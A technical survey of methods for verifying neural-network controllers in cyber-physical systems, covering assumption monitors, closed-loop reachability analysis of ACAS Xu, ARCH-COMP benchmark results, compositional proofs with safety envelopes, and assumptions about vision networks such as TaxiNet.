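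Some assumptions are missing from the contracts altogether. Abadi and Lamport try to prove that two queues connected in a row behave like one longer queue. The proof fails because neither queue's contract prevents both queues from changing their outputs at the same moment, which the specification of the longer queue does not allow. They have to add a separate assumption that the two outputs never change simultaneously.

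Here the failed proof revealed what was missing only because the model could represent two simultaneous changes. Abadi and Lamport also mention a digital circuit that receives a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. If a model allows only the values 0 and 1, no proof attempt will reveal that the circuit depends on the electronics never producing any other value. Broken assumptions like these have caused accidents.

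### Where assumptions come from and who checks them

When engineers divide up a system they have already designed, they can work out what each component needs from the components around it. The supplier of a reusable sensor doesn't know which components will surround it, so the supplier has to write down any assumptions about them, and whoever builds the sensor into a car has to check those assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe finding suitable assumptions as typically a difficult manual process, although algorithms can now build them step by step for some kinds of models.

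No component can guarantee that the road is dry or that pedestrians walk at normal speed. Someone has to check such assumptions against the world, which is possible only if they are written down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) investigated how often researchers write them down. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are computers that sense and control physical processes. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more subjects.

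Of these labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, such as whether its equations describe the vehicle accurately enough. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but many safety guarantees held only for certain starting states. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare, even though many of the systems used them. Li and colleagues highlight a precise sensing assumption in work by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, whose safety guarantee holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing.

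The study measures what researchers write in papers, which may differ from what engineers check before they deploy a system. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broadest label, which covers the general form of the model. The true share is therefore probably above 8.5%. But readers can easily miss a limit on sensor error if it appears only in a general description of a model. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on noise, delay and missing data, and report how the guarantee changes when those limits are relaxed.

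An assumption that was true during testing can become false later. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore propose to check assumptions while the system runs. Their framework, CoCo, has three steps:

1. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down which combination of them is enough for safety, such as "A₁ and A₂".
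2. They build a monitor for each assumption, which estimates the probability that it holds. They calibrate the monitor on recorded runs, so that when it reports 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.
3. They combine the estimates into one level of confidence that the safety proof applies.

A simple way to estimate the probability of "A₁ and A₂" is to multiply the monitors' estimates. If the monitors report 90% and 80%, the product is 72%, which is correct if the assumptions are independent. Without independence, the true probability can be anywhere from 70%, if the two assumptions never fail together, to 80%, if A₂ always fails when A₁ does. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the product's error, but only for two assumptions and under several conditions about independence.

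They tested CoCo in two simulations, both with neural network controllers. In one, a car with a weak engine had 110 steps to get up a hill. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. In both, A₁ was the assumption that the system's state was in a region where verification had succeeded, and A₂ was the assumption that the system behaved as its model predicted. For the car, the state in A₁ meant its starting state and sensor errors. They sometimes broke A₂ by making the hill steeper or jamming one of the underwater vehicle's fins.

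The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a monitor gives more confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the reported confidence and the frequency of safe outcomes.

| | Car: ranking score | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
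|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of A₁ alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Monitor of A₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Combining the monitors improved the ranking in both simulations. For the car, the product was also much better calibrated than either monitor, but for the underwater vehicle it was no better calibrated than the monitor of A₁. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did better there, but it needs recordings of both monitors running together, whereas the product lets separate teams develop and calibrate their monitors independently.

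These results depend on how closely safety was tied to the assumptions holding. When an assumption failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time. A system with larger safety margins would often stay safe after an assumption failed, so the same monitors would raise more false alarms.

False confidence is more dangerous than a false alarm, so Ruchkin and colleagues also calibrated the monitors to be more cautious. This worked for the underwater vehicle, but for the car, the product was still about 18 percentage points higher than the actual chance of success in its worst range of confidence levels. The monitor of A₂ had become more cautious on average, but less cautious when its confidence was at least 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision on whether a system is safe.

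## Checking learned controllers in the closed loop

CoCo's monitors estimate whether an existing safety proof applies. Producing that proof for a learned controller requires closed-loop verification, because a command's effect depends on the system that receives it. Every network in a system can pass open-loop checks while the system still causes collisions. The clearest example is a family of networks for steering aircraft.

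### Networks that pass their checks and still cause collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its designers worked out the advisories in advance and stored them in a large table. To save memory, an early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together are about a thousandth of its size. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. The system chooses a network based on its previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine options).

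These networks became a standard test case for verification tools, but most of that work was open-loop. A typical property, quoted in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), is that the network commands a turn if the other aircraft (the intruder) is directly ahead and approaching. A tool can prove this by analysing a single use of the network, but the proof does not show that the turn comes early enough or that the system will not reverse it a second later.

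Bak and Tran set out to prove that the whole system prevents collisions. They count a state as unsafe if the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. Their model makes several assumptions in the system's favour:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.
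- A collision counts only if it shows up at one of the once-a-second checks.

A proof of safety under these assumptions would give little assurance about flights with noisy sensors or an intruder that turns. But a collision is strong evidence against the networks, because intruders do sometimes fly straight, and neither sensor error nor a slow response could have caused it.

### Searching backwards from a collision

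The search starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. Bak and Tran divide these states into groups by relative position, the two speeds, heading, previous advisory, and whether the vertical separation is changing. This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes exactly which states, one second earlier, would lead into the group under the given advisory.
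2. It runs the networks on those states and keeps only the ones where they would actually issue that advisory.
3. It repeats both steps from the states that remain.

If no states remain, nothing leads to that group of collisions. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a route from a normal start to a collision.

The system has too many possible states to run the networks on each one. Bak and Tran therefore analyse a modified system that rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network receives them, which limits the number of possible inputs. When the search finds a collision in the rounded system, they replay it on the original networks with exact inputs. If the original networks avoid the collision, the grid is too coarse, so they refine it and search again.

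The first grid was already fine enough for the search to find a collision that the original networks also caused, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind, and the system's own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then turns it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

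Another collision may be caused by how the network receives its input. The direction to the intruder is an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so when the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other although the situation has barely changed. A few seconds before this collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at exactly that jump, which Bak and Tran consider a strong candidate for the cause. Checking a property of a single input would not reveal this problem, because it lies in how the advisory changes between two nearly identical situations.

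### A proof that covers a different system

In many of the collisions, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, refined the grid to 250 ft and 50 ft/s, and proved that the rounded system is safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the search again found a collision under the original networks, at 964 ft/s.

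The proof does not cover the original networks even at the higher speeds. Two positions 200 ft apart can round to the same grid point, and the rounded system gives the same advisory for both. The original network receives the exact positions and might advise a left turn at one and a right turn at the other, but the proof used only the advisory at the grid point. A developer could make the proof apply by installing the rounding in the aircraft, which Bak and Tran suggest might help with certification. Rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse.

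Rounding also explains much of the speed of Bak and Tran's method, which never has to work out what a network does between grid points. Earlier researchers needed 227 processor-hours to analyse a similar system with smaller networks for a single pair of aircraft speeds, mostly to bound the networks' possible outputs across 74 million regions. Bak and Tran's method handled the same pair of speeds in 61 seconds, which is at most about two processor-hours on their server.

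### Simulation compared with proof

Before this work, engineers had tested the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each, using their own assumptions and random starting states. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, the batches averaged 17.07 unsafe runs, or about one in 88,000. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in 150 million. At least 93 of those 100 batches therefore contained no unsafe run, so a team that ran only one batch would probably have found no problem.

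The simulations also missed the more extreme cases. With changing vertical separation, every simulated collision involved aircraft flying at 343 ft/s or slower, but the backward search found the collision at 964 ft/s.

These rates don't measure the danger of real flights, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range. To estimate how often collisions would happen in service, engineers need simulations with realistic encounters or a method that bounds the probability. Katz and colleagues bound the probability because a system counts as unsafe in a plain reachability analysis however unlikely the unsafe state is. To keep the bound from being too loose, they begin with one large cell and split it only where the network might choose more than one action. But the average risk can be low even if the system sometimes steers an aircraft into danger, and a search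 for individual collisions can find such cases.

### Following sets of states forwards

Most closed-loop tools start from the initial states and work forwards. *Forward reachability* follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Take a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Enclose the network's outputs, by computing bounds that contain every command it could give for a state in the set.
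3. Push the set through the equations of motion, allowing for all of those commands. The result contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new set touches the unsafe region. If it doesn't, repeat from the first step with the new set.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. The result is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every state the system can reach and usually some it cannot. If the over-approximation stays out of the unsafe region, so does the system. But the extra states go into the next step along with the reachable ones and can produce more extra states.

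Suppose a drone is x metres east and y metres north of its landing point, and its controller always takes it to

x′ = 0.6(x − y), y′ = 0.6(x + y).

Each step turns the drone's position 45 degrees around the landing point and brings it 15% closer. At the start, x and y can each be anything from −1 to 1.

After one step, x′ and y′ are each between −1.2 and 1.2, so a tool that uses boxes stores a box of that size. Neither range could be narrower. But x′ is 1.2 only if the drone started at x = 1 and y = −1, in which case y′ is 0. The box does not record this connection, so it also contains the corner where x′ is 1.2 and y′ is −1.2, which the drone cannot reach. From that corner, the next x would be 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44. This repeats at every step, so the box grows by 20% each time while the drone approaches its landing point.

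| Steps | Largest possible x | Largest x in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 6.19 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 38.34 |

If the drone must stay within 5 m of the landing point in each direction, the proof fails at the ninth step, although the drone is never more than 1.42 m away. Every step used the tightest possible box, so tight bounds on each step do not guarantee a tight bound on the whole run.

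One remedy is to keep track of how each step depends on the one before. Substituting the first step into the second gives x″ = −0.72y, so the exact maximum of x after two steps is 0.72. With a neural network in the loop, tools have to carry upper and lower bounds instead of exact formulas, and the calculation gets longer with every step. Another remedy is to use shapes that can rotate with the set. Splitting the starting box into smaller ones and following each separately helps surprisingly little. Halving the drone's box in both directions makes four boxes to follow and delays the failure by only about four steps.

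*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measured how this error grows for a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. They varied how often the controller acts and recorded the share of the state space from which their analysis guaranteed that the aircraft would stay on the runway.

| Commands per second | Share of the state space with a guarantee |
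|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

Controllers usually perform better when they act more often, so the aircraft probably did not become more dangerous. The same number of seconds contained more steps, and each step added error.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then modelled a controller that acts continuously. They divided the state space into 16,384 cells and replaced the network in each one with a simple linear formula plus a margin for error. This raised the share to 84%, but the guarantee holds only if the margins cover the network's actual behaviour. In around 80% of the cells, existing tools could not determine whether they do, even when one tool had 12 hours for a cell, so the 84% is a promising but unproven estimate.

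### Verified, refuted and unknown

A closed-loop analysis can end in three ways. The requirement is *verified* if the over-approximation never violates it, and *refuted* if the tool finds an actual run that does. The result is *unknown* if the over-approximation violates the requirement but nobody has found an actual run that does. An unknown result may be due to the tool's over-approximation rather than a fault in the system. The drone in the example is safe, but a tool that used boxes would report "unknown" from the ninth step on.

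Even a definite verdict applies only to the model that the tool analysed. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares verification tools on shared benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network must steer an inverted pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second. According to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, every tool that solved this benchmark under the usual assumption, that each command stays in force for 0.05 seconds, verified that the network meets the requirement. The tool immrax, which assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, refuted the same requirement.

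Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. For most advisories the pilot may choose among three accelerations, and the benchmark tests four initial vertical speeds over 10 seconds. The aircraft stays safe for two of these speeds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but for only one if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. For the speed where the results differ, whether the networks keep the aircraft safe depends on the pilot's choices.

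### What current tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, whose networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed, though one tool became much faster. The table gives some of the results, along with the number of times the network acts during the period the proof must cover.

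| Benchmark | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from a braking car | 50 | Verified by all four tools |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 50 | Verified by two tools, unknown for a third |
| Simplified airplane staying within limits | 20 | Refuted by three tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 30 | Verified by two tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 30 | Verified by all four tools |
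| Spacecraft approaching another | 40 | Unknown |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 500 | Verified by one tool, for fewer starting states |

The pole is hard to check because the network acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds. CORA, the tool that succeeded, had to shrink the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

The spacecraft has a fairly simple network and simple physics, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of its distance from the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues give this as the reason nobody has solved the problem. The starting speeds can also be very close to the limit. At the nearest starting point, the limit is about 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so even a small over-approximation breaks the limit. JuliaReach, another of the tools, could prove the requirement after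 halving the range of starting speeds.

Splitting the starting states makes some of the harder proofs possible but takes time. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to verify the quadrotor by dividing its starting states into 1,024 parts. CORA took 33 seconds, so the choice of method can matter more than computing power.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. Both robots avoid the obstacle, but the robust version learned from whole sets of possible states, while the standard version learned from individual states. CORA verified the robust version in 2.3 seconds but needed almost seven minutes for the standard one.

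*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool designed to preserve the connections between steps. It treats all the steps of a run as one long calculation, with linear upper and lower bounds on both the network and the physics. By default it follows boxes, which is fast. Where the boxes are too loose to prove the requirement, it expresses later states in terms of the starting state, as the formula x″ = −0.72y did for the drone. If that is still too loose, it splits the range of a state, either at the start or at a later step, and bounds each part separately. In two tests with the same number of parts, splitting at later steps as well as at the start gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

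Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems adapted from ARCH-COMP, with 10 to 50 steps each. It solved 10 of them, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. But in four of the 10, the requirement is false, and "solved" means only that the tool computed a usable over-approximation. Counting only proved requirements, CLIPPER leads six to five. It improves more clearly on its two closest predecessors. On a problem where a simple car has to reach a target, they took 66 minutes and four and a half hours, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds.

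No tool solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft in this comparison, although two had verified the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP. The results are not directly comparable, because Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous physics with a calculation in discrete steps. This change can reverse a verdict. Several tools had verified the pendulum with continuous physics, but it violates its requirement in the discrete version.

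CLIPPER still reports each set as a box, so rotation causes the same difficulty as in the drone example. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, was faster on the car and the robots, whose headings turn as they move. CLIPPER can also split the range of a single neuron, but these problems never required it, because most of the looseness came from the physics rather than the networks. This may not hold for much larger networks, which these benchmarks do not include.

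### Bounded and unbounded time

The ARCH-COMP proofs cover a fixed period, often only a few seconds. For the car following a braking car, the period is 5 seconds. The proof does not rule out that the cars will be too close one second after that period ends, or that a collision is already unavoidable when it ends.

A forward analysis can cover unlimited time if the set of possible states eventually fits inside the starting set. After two steps, the drone's exact set has x and y between −0.72 and 0.72, inside the starting box. The same argument applies to every later pair of steps, so x and y always stay between −1.2 and 1.2. This is an inductive argument like the one for the braking car. The boxes in the table cannot support such an argument because they grow at every step and never fit back inside the starting box.

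Bak and Tran's proof for the rounded system also covers encounters of any length, because the backward search continued until no earlier states remained.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a third method for the taxiing aircraft. They divide its possible states into a grid of cells, list which cells it can move to from each cell, and follow these moves until the set of occupied cells stops changing. With one command per second, the set settles into a small region around the centre of the runway after 20 seconds, and in the model the aircraft stays there. The method is practical here because only two variables describe the aircraft. The grid would be far too large for the quadrotor, which has 12.

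## Splitting the proof: component-by-component verification of learned controllers

Most closed-loop tools analyse a network and its surroundings together, and their proofs usually cover only a few seconds of operation. An inductive invariant would cover unlimited time, but checking one for a learned controller means reasoning about a network and a physical system at once. Network verifiers can bound a network's outputs but handle physics poorly, while general-purpose solvers can handle simple physics but not thousands of neurons. Several groups have therefore divided the proof so that each tool checks only the part it can handle. The difficulty is then finding a statement that joins the parts.

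### A bridge between the network and its environment

Zhou and Tripakis check whether a given condition I is inductive. The undivided check asks whether I still holds after the network has chosen an action a and the environment has responded. They replace it with two smaller checks, joined by a statement that they call a bridge:

1. If I holds and the network chooses a, then the bridge holds.
2. If the bridge holds and the environment responds to a, then I holds afterwards.

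The first check needs only the network and the second only the environment. If both succeed, so does the undivided check.

Their example is the counter that goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, but now a network controls it. The environment resets the counter if the network's output is zero or more, and adds one if it is negative. Suppose the network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3. The condition to check is "the counter is between 0 and 3".

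A bridge that describes only the outputs, "a is −1 or 1", passes the first check but fails the second. It allows an output of −1 when the counter is at 3, which would lead to 4. The bridge therefore has to record which outputs go with which states. Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm finds such a bridge by splitting the set of states until every piece passes. On the counter, it would proceed like this:

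| Counter | Possible outputs | Possible next values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −1 or 1 | 0 to 4 | Split |
| 0 or 1 | −1 | 1 or 2 | Passes |
| 2 or 3 | −1 or 1 | 0, 3 or 4 | Split |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | Passes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Passes |

The three rows that pass make up the bridge. In each row, a network verifier supplies the possible outputs and a solver checks the next values.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional space. Each network had two layers.

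| Neurons per layer | Undivided check | Divided check |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 48 | 7 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| 56 | 20 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 64 | Over an hour | 0.8 seconds |
| 1,024 | Over an hour | 1.9 seconds |

When the environment also weakened each movement by an unpredictable amount, the largest network took 5.2 seconds. The time depends partly on the number of splits the algorithm has to make, which does not rise steadily with network size. In the tests without noise, the largest network needed 38 splits, while a network half its size needed 60.

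For one network, with 128 neurons per layer, the algorithm proved that the condition is not inductive. The object may still be safe under that network, because it might never reach the state from which the network breaks the condition, and because the condition is stricter than the safety requirement.

The method assumes that someone supplies the right condition and an accurate model of the environment. The tests also had only two state variables. Each split halves every variable's range, which makes four pieces with two variables but would make 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12.

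Other researchers study how to find suitable sets. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest controlled invariant set for systems in which a neural network supplies part of the model of the physics. Within such a set, a safe action always exists, but a particular controller may choose an unsafe one.

### Checking a network against a safe envelope

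A *control envelope* is a rule that specifies which actions a controller may take in each state. If engineers prove that any controller following the rule is safe, they only have to check that their network follows it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a method called VerSAILLE.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a deliberately simple car as an example. The car's position p must stay above zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0. Until the controller next runs, the car stays between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so the car is safe for as long as it drives.

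That proof doesn't involve a network, so we still have to check whether a given network's output v satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every positive p. If T is 1 second, a network that outputs v = −p/2 passes, because p − p/2 is positive. A network that always outputs −1 fails at p = 0.5.

This second part is an open-loop check, and the ACAS Xu networks could pass that kind of check while still causing collisions. The check is enough here because the property being checked comes from a proof about the whole loop. The usual ACAS Xu properties came from people's judgement of which outputs are sensible, and nobody had proved that those properties prevent collisions.

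Teuber and colleagues write the proof about the envelope in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, and an existing technique derives the formula the network must satisfy. They prove that if the network satisfies this formula in every state of the envelope's invariant, the system it controls is safe for unlimited time. The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are right, that the network receives the true state and that the controller runs as often as the model requires.

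The derived formulas are often too complex for standard network verifiers, which accept only linear conditions. Stopping distance, for example, depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace curves with straight-line approximations and divide the problem into cases that a standard verifier can handle. They then test each apparent violation against the exact formula. Their method produced about 19,000 cases for their aircraft study, while a simpler way of listing cases could have produced up to 39 trillion.

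That study covered the networks of VerticalCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues took a proven envelope from earlier work, considered intruders in level flight, and left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

Two of the eight networks passed, the ones for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks failed. In each, the search took between 2 and 83 minutes to find the first violation, and between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region of inputs that contains one. In one case, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses the advice, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. A different advisory would have avoided it.

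The two proofs provide little evidence that the complete system is safe. An encounter may begin with one of the two networks that passed, but a network that failed may take over as soon as the advisory changes. For intruders that climb or descend, a less thorough search found violations even in the two that passed.

### Neural networks that drive on a highway

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a car on a single-lane highway. Their envelope compares where two cars would stop. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at 5 m/s², and the rear car can rely on only 4 m/s². They need 40 m and 50 m respectively to stop, so the rear car must leave a gap of more than 10 m. If it is not yet braking, it also needs room for the distance it will cover before its next decision. The proof in KeYmaera X covers trips of any length and allows reaction times and braking power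 to vary within limits.

Prebet and colleagues then trained two networks, and neither followed the envelope. The verifier took 3.6 hours to check the first network and found 14,917 input regions with violations. Simulations that started from those regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard.

The simulated traffic rarely included emergency stops, so the network had little opportunity to learn about them. Prebet and colleagues ran the network 1,000 times behind a car that braked hard, starting each run from a position where the network could have avoided a crash. It crashed in 99.6% of the runs. They then tried two kinds of safety filter based on the envelope. One replaced unsafe actions with a fallback, and the other chose the network's most likely action among the safe ones. There were no crashes with either filter.

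For the second network, they included sudden braking in the training and used only two layers of 16 neurons. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with violations. Simulations from those regions, with a braking car in front, produced 8,713 crashes. As in the ACAS Xu simulations, randomly chosen test runs missed failures that a systematic search found.

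Prebet and colleagues also found that the written specification and the simulator defined "brake" differently. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's original setup it only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond by accelerating to 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to this setup, so they had to train new networks with a different one. Even then, the car crashed in some simulations despite braking fully, because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse. Those crashes disappeared with finer steps, but in almost all of these cases the car still crashed when the network made the decisions.

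This kind of verification can be done in provers other than KeYmaera X. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) aims to make the approach independent of any particular prover.

### What a vision network has to get right

An envelope is useful only if the controller has accurate information about the state. Many vehicles get that information from a camera and a vision network, but nobody has an equation that predicts the image the camera will record on a wet evening.

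TaxiNet is a 24-layer vision network, developed at Boeing, that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line from each picture, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves both the camera and the network out of the proof. It uses the rest of the system to work out what conditions the estimates must meet to keep the aircraft safe.

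The result is the *weakest assumption*, which rules out only what it must. A vision system satisfies it exactly when the complete system is safe. The algorithm computes it as follows:

1. It builds a model of the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states, and lets the estimates take any value, however wrong.
2. It marks the states where the aircraft has broken a limit.
3. It works backwards and also marks each state from which the aircraft can break a limit whatever the next estimate is.
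4. It merges states that look the same from outside, and counts a merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
5. It removes the errors. The sequences of positions and estimates that remain are the permitted ones.

The assumption requires much less than accurate vision. The coarsest version of the model divides both the distance and the heading into three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, and the assumption permits all three, although two of them are wrong. When the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, any estimate is safe for one step, because no single command can take the aircraft past a limit.

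The weakest assumption is also small. In the coarsest version, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption about the estimates has seven. With 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. That calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The size of the vision network doesn't affect the calculation, because the algorithm never examines the network.

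Completing the proof would require showing that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they use a monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates the assumption. The monitor can't use the aircraft's true position, since the vision network is there to estimate it, so it checks a version of the assumption that involves only estimates.

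In their model, the starting position is known and each command has a fixed effect, so the monitor in effect calculates the aircraft's position from the commands the estimates have triggered. It then blocks any estimate that would lead to a dangerous command. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slippery patch would make this calculation wrong.

The monitor is also more likely to stop the aircraft at least once on a longer run. Using the network's error rates on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Stopping is a reasonable response on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight would need another fallback.

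### Error rates in place of images

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) ask instead how likely an accident is, given the errors the vision network actually makes. For each position and heading of the aircraft, they count how often TaxiNet gives each estimate on a set of labelled images. They replace the camera and the network in the model with these frequencies, which they treat as known probabilities when calculating the chance of an accident.

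TaxiNet put the heading in the right range for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore measure the two conditions separately and define a scenario as 20 steps in one of them.

They summarize each scenario by calculating, for every starting state, the probability of breaking a limit and the probability of ending in each other state. Two summaries are enough to work out what happens in two scenarios in a row. The aircraft can fail in the first, or it can finish the first safely and fail in the second from the state it reached. The table gives the highest probability of failure over two scenarios for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and pointing straight.

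| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark.

Calculating the summaries took about 80 seconds, and combining them is almost instant. Without the summaries, the calculation for 64 bright scenarios in a row took eight minutes.

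If nobody can predict the order of the scenarios, Watson and colleagues use a form of inductive invariant. They look for a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible positions with two properties. If the condition holds before any scenario, the probability of failure in that scenario is at most ε, and the condition holds again afterwards for the runs that did not fail. The probability of failure within k scenarios is then at most

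1 − (1 − ε)^k.

This has the same form as the constant-hazard formula, with a scenario in place of a step. For bright scenarios alone, they proved the bound with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mix of bright and dark scenarios, they needed ε = 0.306, which raises that limit to 97%. The second bound is valid but guarantees very little, though it does give a reason not to use this network for taxiing in the dark.

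The method gave a stronger result in a simulation of a small race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. The bound on the risk is zero for any number of straight sections, if the car starts from a suitable position. The bound is 13% per section for any mix of straight sections and right turns, and 74% when left turns are included. The controller completes all three kinds of section when it receives the car's true position, so the failures come from errors in estimating that position.

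Watson and colleagues caution that their models are abstract and that readers should take the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt". The bounds also treat measured frequencies as exact, so an error that never appeared in the images gets a probability of zero, though it may only be rare. And the model draws each step's error independently, but a shadow or dirty lens can spoil many images in a row, and a controller that recovers from a single wrong estimate may not recover from a long run of them.

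### The problem of specifying sight

Critics of such proofs can object that nobody can write a formal specification of "sees correctly". Păsăreanu and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had no agreed definition of correctness for such networks. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers. A formula that identified every such image containing a red traffic light would itself be an image-recognition system, and someone would have to show that it was correct.

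One can avoid writing that formula by starting from examples. Păsăreanu and colleagues grouped inputs with known labels into clusters and used a verifier to prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a region around each cluster's centre. On an ACAS Xu network, they proved this for 125 regions. For another 52, they could only rule out particular wrong answers. These proofs assume that the right answer is the same everywhere in a region. They also don't cover inputs between the regions, so the system needs a guard that recognises those inputs and takes a safe action.

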